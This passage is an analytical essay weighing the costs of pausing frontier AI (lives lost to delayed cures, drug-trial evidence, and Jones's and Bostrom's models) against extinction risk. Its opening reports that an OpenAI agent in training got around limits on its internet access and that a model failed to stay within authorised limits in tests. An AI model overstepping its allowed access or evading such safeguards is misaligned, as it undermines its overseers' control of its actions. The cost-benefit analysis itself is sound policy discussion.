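
OpenAI took a broader step in September, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that OpenAI would stop all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models. The pause had no fixed length, and OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed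 within its authorised limits in internal tests.

Neither company appears to have published what these pauses cost. OpenAI's revenue seems to have kept rising. The Business Times put its annual rate above $40 billion in mid-August, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion in late September. This growth does not show that the pauses cost nothing. Customers were paying for models that OpenAI had already trained, and it began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, days after the first pause ended. A delay in training would reduce sales later, if at all, and nobody knows how fast revenue would have grown without the pauses.

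If a two-week pause delayed all of OpenAI's growth by two weeks, the company would directly lose at most about two weeks of sales at the later, higher rate. At $70 billion a year, that is about $2.7 billion, not counting customers who left for good. Part of that money would go to rivals, so that part would not be a loss to society. But a company's accounts leave out most of what its customers would have gained from a better model, including any medical discoveries they would have made with it.

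These pauses are also a poor guide to the cost of a compulsory one. A company that pauses voluntarily can choose when to stop and which work to exempt, so it will tend to choose the cheapest pause available. A law could force it to stop at a much worse time, but could also stop its competitors, which would remove one of the main costs of pausing alone. OpenAI and Anthropic bore that cost even though other people would have suffered much of the harm from another break-in. They may have been protecting their reputations or hoping to prevent regulation, but their decisions suggest they thought they could afford to pause for a few weeks.

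## Counting lives lost to delay

The most serious harm that opponents attribute to slowing AI is lost lives. They argue that some of the people who will die in the coming years would survive if AI produced new treatments sooner. The argument usually starts from the current number of deaths, which Bostrom puts at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. That is accurate, since StatisticsTimes' *World death and birth rate* (2024), which uses United Nations data, gives 170,463 a day for 2024. The 2026 projections in *All countries*, a table from the French demographic institute INED, imply almost 64 million deaths among 8.3 billion people. Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, expect the number to keep rising as the world's population ages.

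But these are deaths from all causes, and no AI would prevent all of them. A safety measure is responsible only for the deaths that AI would have prevented if the measure had not delayed it.

### From all deaths to deaths from delay

To get from 62 million to the cost of a particular measure, we need to multiply by several other numbers:

deaths from delay = D × s × f × t × r

D is the number of people who die each year, 62 million, and s is the share of those deaths that AI could eventually avert. f is the fraction of that share that depends on frontier systems (the most capable general models) rather than specialised medical software. The measure delays frontier systems by t years, and r is the fraction of that delay that reaches patients. Anyone who says that a one-year slowdown would kill 62 million people is assuming that s, f and r all equal 1.

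Even Bostrom sets s slightly lower. He assumes that superintelligence could bring everyone's death rate down to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would still leave about 6 million deaths a year. If AI cured only heart disease, cancer, dementia and the other noncommunicable diseases, s would be about three-quarters. These diseases caused 74 percent of deaths in 2023, according to World Health Organization estimates in *Public health round-up*.

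Other deaths happen because people cannot get treatments that already exist. According to INED, 41.9 of every 1,000 babies born in Africa die before their first birthday, compared with 3.2 in Europe. Africa has about 48 million births a year, so the gap accounts for roughly 1.8 million deaths a year, most of which doctors know how to prevent. New drugs would not help these children much without clinics to deliver them, though faster economic growth from AI might help pay for the clinics.

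The value of s also has to account for the chance that AI averts far fewer deaths than hoped. Someone who thinks AI has a 10 percent chance of averting nearly all deaths, and will otherwise avert 1 percent of them, should set s at about 11 percent.

The last factor, r, is easy to get wrong because new treatments take years to pass trials. Those years postpone the loss from a delay in AI but don't reduce it. If a cure would have reached patients in 2040 and a one-year delay moves it to 2041, patients lose a full year of its benefits whether the trials took one year or ten. Trials reduce the loss only if new drugs have to queue for them. If companies already have more promising drugs than they can afford to test, a drug that AI finds a year late may reach patients only a few months late.

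Suppose AI could eventually avert half of all deaths, half of that benefit needs frontier systems, a measure delays those systems by three months, and half of the delay reaches patients. The measure would then lead to about 1.9 million deaths. I made these values up, but they are not especially unfavorable to the argument against delay. The result is about a thirtieth of the 62 million deaths suggested for a full year's delay, though it would still be a great many deaths.

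### The break-even reduction in risk

Counted in lives, a measure is worthwhile if it prevents at least as many expected deaths as it causes. Extinction would kill about 8.3 billion people, so lowering the risk by one percentage point saves 83 million lives on average. If a one-year delay postponed the end of all deaths by a full year, 62 million more people would die, and the delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points to prevent as many deaths as it caused. If AI would avert a tenth of deaths, the delay would have to lower the risk by 0.075 points.

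The table gives the break-even for three lengths of delay, in percentage points of extinction risk. It assumes that all the benefits depend on frontier systems and that patients wait the full length of the delay, so it errs in favour of the argument against delay.

| Delay | AI would avert all deaths | AI would avert a tenth | AI would avert a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 0.18 | 0.018 | 0.0018 |
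| One year | 0.75 | 0.075 | 0.0075 |
| Ten years | 7.5 | 0.75 | 0.075 |

Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5 percent could not justify a ten-year moratorium if AI would otherwise end all deaths, even if the moratorium eliminated that risk. If AI would avert only a tenth of deaths, they could justify a moratorium that cut the risk by at least 0.75 percentage points.

*Guys I might be an e acc*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows how much depends on s. Its author had mostly agreed with a book calling for a halt to AI, then did some "napkin math" on a ten-year pause that would cut the risk from 10 to 5 percent. With 60 million deaths a year, the pause adds 600 million ordinary deaths. The lower risk saves 400 million of 8 billion people on average, leaving a net loss of 200 million lives, so the author tentatively opposed the pause.

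The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that AGI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived. If AGI averted only half of them, 300 million people would die because of the wait, and the pause would still save 100 million more lives than it lost. The pause saves lives on balance as long as AGI would avert less than two-thirds of deaths. The author spent far more words on how much to value humanity's future than on this assumption, although either could change the conclusion.

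None of this shows how much a year of delay would reduce the risk, which would depend on what researchers and governments did with the time. Like Bostrom's, the calculation also leaves out future generations.

### Lives and years of life

Counting deaths gives an 85-year-old's death the same weight as a child's. Most people who die in an ordinary year are old, whereas extinction would kill people of every age, who have about 40 years left on average by Bostrom's estimate. If new treatments gave each person they saved ten more years, postponing them by a year would lose 620 million years of life, while extinction would lose about 332 billion. The break-even would then fall from 0.75 points to about 0.19.

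This correction disappears if AI ends ageing. Bostrom's assumption about death rates implies a life expectancy of around 1,400 years, so an 85-year-old who dies just before the breakthrough loses nearly as many years as a child would, and the break-even returns to about 0.75. Counting years of life therefore strengthens the case for precaution mainly if AI brings only ordinary medical improvements.

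A count of deaths also leaves out the time people gain by waiting. One commenter on the LessWrong post imagined a pause that would only delay extinction by ten years. By the author's method, that pause would cause 600 million extra deaths, although it would also give people 80 billion more years of life.

*How would you estimate the value of delaying AGI by 1 day*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calculates the life gained by delay instead. Its author assumes a 10 percent chance of extinction and rounds the population up to 10 billion, so each day of delay adds a billion days of life on average. This leaves out the patients who die during that day. If AI would have given each of them ten more years, the loss is up to 620 million days, not far below the gain. If it would have given them 1,400 years, the loss is about 87 billion days, far more than the gain.

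The break-even also differs from person to person. For a one-year delay, it is the person's chance of dying that year from something AI would have cured. Bostrom puts the annual death rate of healthy people in their early twenties at 0.05 to 0.08 percent, so they would gain from a delay that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. A patient with a 30 percent chance of dying within the year would need a cut of 30 points. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are comfortable now. The average of 0.75 doesn't show this conflict, and a policy that suits most people could still be bad for most cancer patients.

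### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* makes the most detailed case for a high s. He predicts that powerful AI, by which he means something like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", could make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years of its creation.

Amodei argues that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. A few researchers make these discoveries, often repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Some of the discoveries could have come much earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Many of the discoveries don't depend on each other, so a large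 number of very able AI researchers could pursue them at once. He guesses that this would speed up the discoveries at least tenfold.

He does not expect a hundredfold speed-up, because of several bottlenecks. Cells take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments take months, and human studies take years. Biological data is often noisy, and the body is so complex that it is hard to isolate the effect of any one change. Trials also involve a lot of bureaucracy.

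Amodei admits he has no rigorous method for the forecast and expects to be wrong in the details. The CRISPR example is less convincing than it looks, because we remember the overlooked ideas that worked and forget the many that would have led nowhere. He also runs a company that has opened its own laboratory and sells AI to drug companies. But he now wants to slow frontier development while still expecting these benefits, so he isn't simply arguing that precaution does more harm than the risk.

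### What AI has done for drugs so far

AI has sped up the early stages of drug development. CNA's *Big Pharma, with eye on Anthropic, says AI is shrinking drug discovery* reports that large drug companies have cut the time to produce a new molecule and start testing it in people by up to half. Novo Nordisk says it now designs and tests a molecule in about three rounds of four weeks rather than eight rounds of eight weeks, which would cut the total from 64 weeks to about 12. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* claims an average of 13 months from the start of a project to a molecule worth testing in people, against an industry average of two and a half to four years. These are the companies' own figures, and Insilico sells the technology.

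A drug then has to pass three phases of trials. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment. According to CNA, researchers counted 129 AI-enabled drugs in clinical testing in March 2026, up from about 117 eight months earlier, and most were still in the early phases. So far the faster start has not led to many new drugs.

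Insilico's rentosertib is one of the more promising AI-designed drugs. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that usually kills within a few years. Insilico used AI to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes a phase 2a trial in China that randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. According to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*, patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air at the end than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports similar rates of side effects in all four groups.

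That is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 people, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether patients live longer. Insilico began a phase 3 trial in September 2026, with 320 patients at 47 Chinese sites. City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) reports that each patient will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks and that the trial should end in late 2029. That is more than three years, longer than the time Insilico says it saves on designing a molecule.

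Takeda's zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, has got further. Two phase 3 trials, of 693 and 1,108 adults, compared it with a placebo and with apremilast, an older drug (HealthDay, *AAD*, 2026). After 16 weeks, psoriasis had improved by at least 90 percent in 61 and 52 percent of patients on zasocitinib, compared with 5 and 4 percent on the placebo and about 16 percent on apremilast (Fierce Biotech, *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data*, 2026). In another trial, zasocitinib cleared the skin completely in more than 35 percent of patients, over two and a half times the rate for a rival drug (BioSpace, *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*).

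According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), the FDA had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug as of October 2026, and it should decide on the most advanced candidate, the psoriasis drug zasocitinib, in early 2027. Some people dispute whether zasocitinib counts as AI-discovered, since the company that discovered it combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. Psoriasis rarely kills, so the drug would avert very few deaths.

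Zasocitinib also bears on a dispute about how quickly trials could be run. Amodei thinks they are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so their effects are hard to detect. He expects AI to find much better drugs, whose trials could take about a year from start to finish. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* replies that the length of a trial mostly depends on things like recruiting patients and satisfying regulators, however good the drug is. Zasocitinib beat the placebo by more than ten to one at 16 weeks, but the two trials were designed to run for 52 and 60 weeks, presumably because Takeda needed to study longer-term safety and whether the benefit lasted. A very effective drug can therefore have a smaller trial without having a much shorter one. Amodei's best example on the other side is the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which regulators authorised in about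 nine months, though in an emergency and with exceptional public funding.

It is also unclear whether AI drugs succeed more often. City News Service cites a 2024 analysis in which 80 to 90 percent of AI-discovered molecules passed phase 1, well above the industry average, but only 40 percent passed phase 2, which the researchers considered normal. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports a phase 2 success rate of 45 percent at AI-focused companies, compared with 29 percent across the industry. The two phase 2 rates for AI drugs are close, so the disagreement is mostly about what rate is normal. Both samples are small.

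AI might eventually help with the trials themselves. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* reports that the start-up BioinvestGPT, which simulates trials on virtual patients, correctly predicted five of six results. Six is too few to show much, but companies could test other drugs sooner if they avoided trials of drugs that would fail. For now, according to a McKinsey report that KSL cites, investors in AI drug discovery put most of their money into designing molecules rather than the slow work of proving that they help patients. That makes a queue for trials more likely, which would reduce r.

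### AI in clinical care

AI can also save lives by helping doctors use what they already know. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with software that sorted the images by risk and marked suspicious areas. According to results published in 2025, radiologists using the software found 29 percent more cancers and did 44 percent fewer readings. The trial did not measure deaths, and some of the extra cancers might never have become dangerous.

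There is also some evidence from general models. OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, studied nearly 40,000 patient visits in 2025. Clinicians who had an assistant built on an OpenAI model made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. The study did not find a statistically significant difference in patient outcomes, and OpenAI had an interest in the result. Still, clinics short of experienced doctors might benefit from such a tool long before a new drug reached them.

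### Could medical AI continue during a slowdown?

Supporters of precaution often reply that a slowdown could exempt medicine. The evidence above mostly supports them. Insilico's drug-design software and the mammogram reader are specialised tools, and a limit on training the largest general models would not affect either. Bostrom accepts that specialised AI might produce a medical breakthrough, and says effective anti-ageing treatments would make it reasonable to wait much longer for superintelligence. He estimates that if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, a 50-year wait would carry about the same risk of death as a wait of less than ten years does now.

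But most of this evidence comes from past projects, and the next ones may depend more on general systems. Amodei forecasts a "virtual biologist" that chooses experiments, directs robots or people to carry them out, and invents new methods. He says the most common misunderstanding is that he means a better tool for analysing data. Specialised software cannot do everything he describes, and if he is right, f could be close to 1 for the largest gains. Asked about curing all disease, Aliza Apple, who runs an Eli Lilly programme that shares its AI models with smaller companies, told Reuters, "It would be great for them to cure one." She thinks such claims overstate what the technology can do now.

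A slowdown could also target a narrower activity than frontier training. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, list new cures among the benefits that a slowdown might delay. They want the government to prepare the option of slowing automated AI research, in which AI systems build their successors, and they hope that good preparation would let AI's other capabilities advance and spread faster than they do today. Slowing only automated research would leave most current medical uses unaffected, but it would delay Amodei's virtual biologist if such research turned out to be the quickest way to build one.

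The models that companies have already released would remain available even if all frontier training stopped. Hospitals and drug companies could keep using them and would probably get better at it, as Penda's clinicians did with an existing model. Patients would lose only the added benefit of the models that would have replaced them. Nobody has measured how many lives that added benefit would save.

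## Weighing economic growth against extinction risk

Counting deaths leaves out higher income, the other main benefit people expect from AI. Charles Jones, a Stanford growth economist, weighs income against extinction risk using the value people place on a year of life. According to notes from Markus Academy (2023), he was presenting the idea by 26 May 2023, four days before the Center for AI Safety released its extinction statement. Jones (2023) set out the full model that November in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024.

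### When to switch the AI off

Jones imagines a planner who decides for everyone how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year it runs, consumption per person grows by 10 percent, about five times the American average over the past 150 years, and there is a fixed chance that the AI kills everyone. To keep the mathematics simple, the planner chooses the number of years at the start. All the growth and risk then occur at once, and the survivors' income stays the same forever.

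Running the AI for one more year is worthwhile as long as

δ × v < g

Here g is the yearly growth, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones estimates v from the value of a statistical life, $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6.

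With a 1 percent risk, the danger from another year of AI is therefore equivalent to losing 6 percent of consumption, while the AI raises consumption by 10 percent. As people get richer they have more to lose by dying, so v rises, and the planner stops the AI when v reaches g/δ, which is 10. With a 2 percent risk, the first year's loss would be equivalent to 12 percent of consumption, which is more than the 10 percent gain, so the planner never switches the AI on.

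How soon v reaches 10 depends on how quickly extra money loses value to people as they consume more. Economists call this curvature or risk aversion and measure it with γ. When γ is 1 ("log utility"), doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar. When γ is 2, the value falls to a quarter, and when γ is 3, to an eighth.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of AI at 1 percent annual risk | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction | Years of AI at 2 percent annual risk |
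|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33 percent | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4 percent | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2 percent | 0 |

With log utility, the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of ending humanity in return for a 55-fold rise in living standards. By comparison, American income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870.

Jones says that his two risk figures are "completely made up", and that he chose 10 percent growth to give AI the benefit of the doubt. The growth figure matters as much as the risk, because if AI raised growth only to 5 percent, a 1 percent annual risk would be too high for any value of γ. An opponent of precaution who cites the 40-year result therefore has to defend 10 percent growth, an annual risk well below 2 percent and log utility.

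### Diminishing returns to income

Jones counts being dead as zero and a year of life at today's American living standard as 6. If γ is 2, doubling consumption raises a year's value to 6.5, and a tenfold rise takes it to 6.9. The value can never pass 7, so even infinite wealth would make a year of life only a sixth better, while extinction would take away all 6. Jones (2025) put this more simply in the slides for a talk: "We do not need a 4th flat screen TV". With log utility, a year's value has no ceiling, and a 55-fold rise in consumption takes it to 10.

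The ceiling matters most in the extreme case of a singularity, which Jones defines as infinite consumption. He examines this case in a fuller model, where the economy grows by 2 percent a year without AI and adopting AI carries a one-time risk of extinction. With γ at 2, the planner would accept a risk of at most 7 percent in return for infinite consumption. The limit would be 14 percent if the alternative were no growth, but ordinary growth would provide about half of the gain anyway. With log utility, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that unappealing and points out that many economics papers use a γ above 1.

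*‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024), which extends Jones's model for readers in the effective altruism movement, includes an objection to the ceiling from the economist Philip Trammell. Someone with infinite wealth today can live better than someone with infinite wealth a thousand years ago, because there are more things to buy, including medicines. The example of the fourth television shows only that returns diminish when people buy more of the same good. If AI led to new kinds of goods, the ceiling would rise and the planner would accept more risk.

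Under Jones's rule, the risk a person would accept also depends on how rich they are. If γ is 2, a person living on half the average American's consumption has a v of 2.5 and would accept an annual risk of up to 4 percent for 10 percent growth. A person living on twice the average has a v of 13 and would refuse anything above about 0.8 percent. AI founders are rich, so by this reasoning they should be among the most cautious people. In his slides, Jones wonders whether entrepreneurs are not very risk averse. If so, they may be taking risks on behalf of people who would refuse them.

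### Longer lives

Jones's planner accepts a much higher risk of extinction if AI also cuts death rates. In the fuller model, people ordinarily have a 1 percent chance of dying each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. Jones supposes that AI halves that chance, doubling life expectancy to 200. The table shows the highest one-time risk of extinction that the planner would accept.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10 percent growth | Infinite consumption | 10 percent growth, death rates halved |
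|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35 percent | 93 percent | 57 percent |
| 2 | 4.9 percent | 7.1 percent | 29 percent |
| 3 | 1.9 percent | 2.6 percent | 26.5 percent |

For cautious people, halving death rates is worth far more than infinite consumption. Extra money can raise their well-being only up to a limit, but an extra year of life is worth as much as any other year. Jones says that longer life and extinction are "in the same units", because both change a person's chance of being alive. Someone who would otherwise die of cancer has much the same reason to fear that death as to fear dying in an extinction.

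The figure of about a quarter comes from how Jones values the future, with each year worth 1 percent less than the one before. A life expectancy of 100 years is then worth 50 years now, and one of 200 years is worth about 67. A 75 percent chance of 67 years is worth about 50, so a person who cared only about length of life would accept a risk of up to 25 percent for the longer life expectancy.

This result depends heavily on how many deaths AI would prevent, which also determined the outcome of most of the calculations about lives lost to delay. If AI cut death rates by a tenth, Jones's formula would give a limit of just under 10 percent when γ is 2. He also assumes that death rates fall as soon as the planner adopts the AI, which leaves out the years that new treatments spend in trials.

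Jones also acknowledges that his planner treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people, because each person's chance of dying is the same either way. Many people think extinction is worse, and a planner who agreed with them would accept less risk.

Giving more weight to the future favours caution if AI brings only wealth, but not if it also lowers death rates. When Jones lowers the discount rate in the singularity case, the highest acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent for a γ of 2. If AI also halves death rates, the limit instead rises from 30 to 91 percent. The birth rate stays the same while fewer people die, so the population grows faster for ever, and the planner adds up everyone's welfare. Jones checks this with an example in which the number of births is fixed, and the limit is still 50 percent. He rejected log utility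 partly because it recommended gambling on almost certain extinction. A 91 percent limit seems just as good a reason to doubt a planner who values extra people in this way.

### Ordinary growth and the choice to pause

Jones's first model has no economic growth when the AI is off, which makes switching it off look worse than it would be. Houlden allows 2 percent growth without AI and spreads the risk over the years the AI runs. With nearly logarithmic utility and Jones's original figures of 10 percent growth and 1 percent risk, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15. In another case, the planner no longer runs the AI at all. The change matters less if AI growth is very fast, because 2 percent growth adds little for people who are already very rich.

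Houlden also allows the planner to wait while researchers make the AI safer. He assumes that AI would bring 30 percent growth at an annual risk of 1 percent, and that a six-month pause would reduce the risk to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause is worthwhile only when γ is low and either the planner discounts the future very little or the risk falls to 0.9 percent. In the best case, it raises the value of the future by 3.27 percent. In other cases, it lowers that value by around 0.4 percent. A planner with a high γ would run the AI only briefly anyway, which is presumably why such a planner gains less from a slightly safer AI.

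He then asks how long the best pause would be if each year of waiting cut the annual risk by 10 or 20 percent. In his original table, the best choice is a long pause in some cases, including one of 13 years that reduces the annual risk to 0.27 percent, and no pause in others. In August 2025 he added a correction because his program had found local rather than global optima, so it had missed better answers that were very different from the ones it chose. With the corrected code, a pause is best in some further cases. Houlden left the old table in the post, so anyone who quotes that table will make pausing look less attractive than his model implies.

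The model still favors pausing in one respect, because it assumes that risk falls automatically while the planner waits. Houlden himself says that a pause without investment in safety is unlikely to make AI safer. Safety can also improve over time in Bostrom's model, but he uses it to ask when existing people should want superintelligence to arrive.

### How much to spend on safety

Jones's first paper treats the risk as fixed, so the planner can only accept it or refuse it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will develop AI anyway and asks how much society should pay to make it safer. He leaves future generations out of his main calculation.

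If a life is valued at 10 million dollars, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars per person, more than a year of American GDP per person (about 85,000 dollars). Spread over 20 years, that is more than 5 percent of GDP a year, though less spending is justified if it removes only part of the risk. He compares this with the Covid pandemic, when the United States lost about 4 percent of GDP as people cut back their activity to avoid a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

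The comparison with Covid shows that people will give up a lot to avoid dying, but not that 4 percent was the right amount, and Jones doesn't claim that it was. People also knew they could reduce their risk from Covid by staying at home, whereas nobody knows how much a given sum would reduce the risk from AI.

Jones's model therefore needs an assumption about how much spending reduces the risk. The baseline case assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction over the next ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter. Jones finds that society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which would reduce the risk to 0.67 percent. If the starting risk is 0.5 percent, the best amount falls to 8.3 percent of GDP. If he also counts a future generation the size of the present population, it rises to 29.5 percent.

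In some cases the best amount to spend is zero. In the model, spending is worthwhile only if its effectiveness, multiplied by what people would pay to avoid the removable part of the risk, exceeds 1. The product is 3 in the baseline case, but it would fall below 1 if the risk were 0.1 percent or if only a tenth of the risk were removable. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the other inputs. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs.

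The baseline result is hard to reconcile with Jones's own arithmetic. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP costs about 13,400 dollars per person a year, or 134,000 dollars over ten years. Jones says people would pay 100,000 dollars to remove the whole 1 percent risk. The programme removes only a third of it, which is worth about 33,000 dollars. The discrepancy seems to arise because the model mixes units, treating ten years of GDP as one unit of income but valuing a life at 180 times one year's consumption. If the test counted all ten years of spending as a cost, the baseline would score 0.3 and the best amount to spend would be zero.

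This doesn't undermine the basic calculation, which needs no model. Spending 1 percent of GDP for ten years costs about 8,500 dollars per person, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of death by at least 0.085 percentage points. Under Jones's assumption about effectiveness, it would lower a 1 percent risk by about 0.03 points, which isn't enough, and a 5 percent risk by about 0.17 points, which is more than enough. The first few projects might also achieve much more per dollar than he assumes. The case for spending 1 percent of GDP therefore depends on how large the risk is and how much the spending would reduce it, and neither is well known.

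Jones repeats in the published chapter that spending at least 1 percent of GDP is justified in most of the cases he considers. In January 2026 he told Gilson (2026), who wrote about the work for Stanford's business school, that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year.

### Accepting a risk and paying to reduce it

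Jones's two papers are consistent, even though the first could be cited to defend accepting a 25 percent risk of extinction and the second to demand hundreds of billions of dollars to reduce a 1 percent risk. Jones values life highly in both, so his planner will accept a large risk to make lives longer and will also pay a lot to reduce that risk.

The 25 percent limit means only that adopting AI is better than never having it, not that adopting it today is better than adopting it after a year of safety tests. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further. His first paper therefore gives no support to opponents of audits or reporting duties, since neither requires anyone to give up AI. The second paper gives little support to a moratorium, because it counts only money as a cost and leaves out the cures and growth that a delay would postpone.

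Jones's case for spending does not depend on counting future generations. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley likewise argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, even without counting future generations, implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes in general. Someone who cares only about people alive today can therefore still support expensive precautions, provided that the precautions work.

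Other economists have questioned what both papers leave out. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that this kind of work assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without examining its incentives to help or harm them. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) calls models like Jones's indispensable, but says that consumption, utility and survival leave out much of what makes a life good. If people lost their independence to machines but stayed rich and healthy, Jones's planner would count that as a success.

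The planner is also an unrealistic simplification, because in practice companies make the decisions. harsimony (2024), a blogger who adapted the first paper in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, calls the assumption that society can decide collectively "a big if!". Jones told Gilson that companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each one keeps racing because slowing down alone wouldn't stop the others. He suggests taxing AI chips to pay for safety research.

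The economist Judith Chevalier accepts Jones's main conclusion but points out that he doesn't specify who would pay. In *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025), she considers having each national government pay in proportion to the size of its economy. This arrangement would be hard to sustain, because a country that paid nothing would be just as well protected by the others' spending.

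## Choosing when to launch if waiting also kills

Nick Bostrom has published two papers on what is lost by delaying a powerful technology, with opposing conclusions. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003) he counted everyone who might ever live, while in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) he counts only people who are already alive.

Bostrom argued in 2003 that people who count all future lives should care far more about safety than speed. They do have a reason to hurry, because a civilisation that spread to other stars could support enormous numbers of people living good lives, and every year humanity takes to get there is a year in which those people never live. But stars last for billions of years. If humanity's future lasts a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1 percent of it, and so does one percentage point of extinction risk. Cutting the risk by one point would therefore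 be worth a delay of millions of years.

This way of counting is the impersonal view. The person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist anyway. On this view, extinction is terrible because it kills eight billion people, but the generations who would have come later lose nothing, because they never exist. Delay also becomes much worse, since about 170,000 of the people who count die every day.

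### Launching now or never

Bostrom begins the 2026 paper with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. People have 40 years left on average without it and can expect 1,400 if the launch succeeds, but if it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability of failure x, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds as long as x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 percent. If success gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. If it gave them 44 years, the limit would be 9 percent. The 97 percent figure therefore depends on superintelligence ending ageing and on everyone getting the benefit.

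Like the limits in Jones's first paper, the threshold shows only that launching is better than never launching. At a 96 percent risk, life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56, but only because the 4 percent chance of survival would bring a life long enough to outweigh the near-certainty of immediate death.

### How long to wait

Bostrom next lets safety research reduce the risk by a fixed fraction each year. Meanwhile, the average person has a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year (1 in 40). Someone who dies waiting loses only a chance of a long life, because the launch might have failed anyway. Waiting another year is therefore worthwhile, roughly, while

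yearly fall in risk > 2.5 percent × chance that a launch would succeed

Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting removes 5 percentage points of risk and loses about 1.25 points (2.5 percent of 50), so it is clearly worth it. After 9.4 years the risk is about 19 percent and is falling by only 2 points a year, which no longer makes up for the loss from waiting, so the best choice is to launch.

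The table gives the best delay for other cases, calculated from the formula in Bostrom's appendix.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1 percent a year | Risk falls 10 percent a year | Risk falls 50 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months |
| 20 percent | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50 percent | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80 percent | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |
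| 95 percent | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years |

A short wait is enough when safety improves quickly, but waiting is mostly futile when it improves very slowly. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent of its value each year, a ten-year delay would lower it only to 45 percent, while about a fifth of the people alive today would die. Long waits make sense only when the risk is very high and safety improves at a moderate or slow pace. If the risk is above 97 percent and never falls, the best choice is never to launch.

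In this model, a launch after a short delay can still be dangerous. In the 50 percent example, launching on the best date still has almost a one-in-five chance of killing everyone. The rate of safety progress matters as much as the starting risk, and nobody has measured that rate.

### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds three complications. The table applies them to the 50 percent example, and each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above. The last column shows the highest risk at which launching now would still be better than never launching. Both columns come from his formulas.

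| Assumption added | Best wait | Highest risk for "now or never" |
|---|---|---|
| Safety improves by 10 percent a year | 9.4 years | 97 percent |
| Each future year counts 3 percent less than the year before | 11.3 years | 44 percent |
| Life after success is twice as good | 6.7 years | 72 percent |
| Extra years are worth less the more a person has | 8.4 years | 61 percent |

At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 1.8 times as much as one of 40 years, so people have less reason to gamble on getting the longer life.

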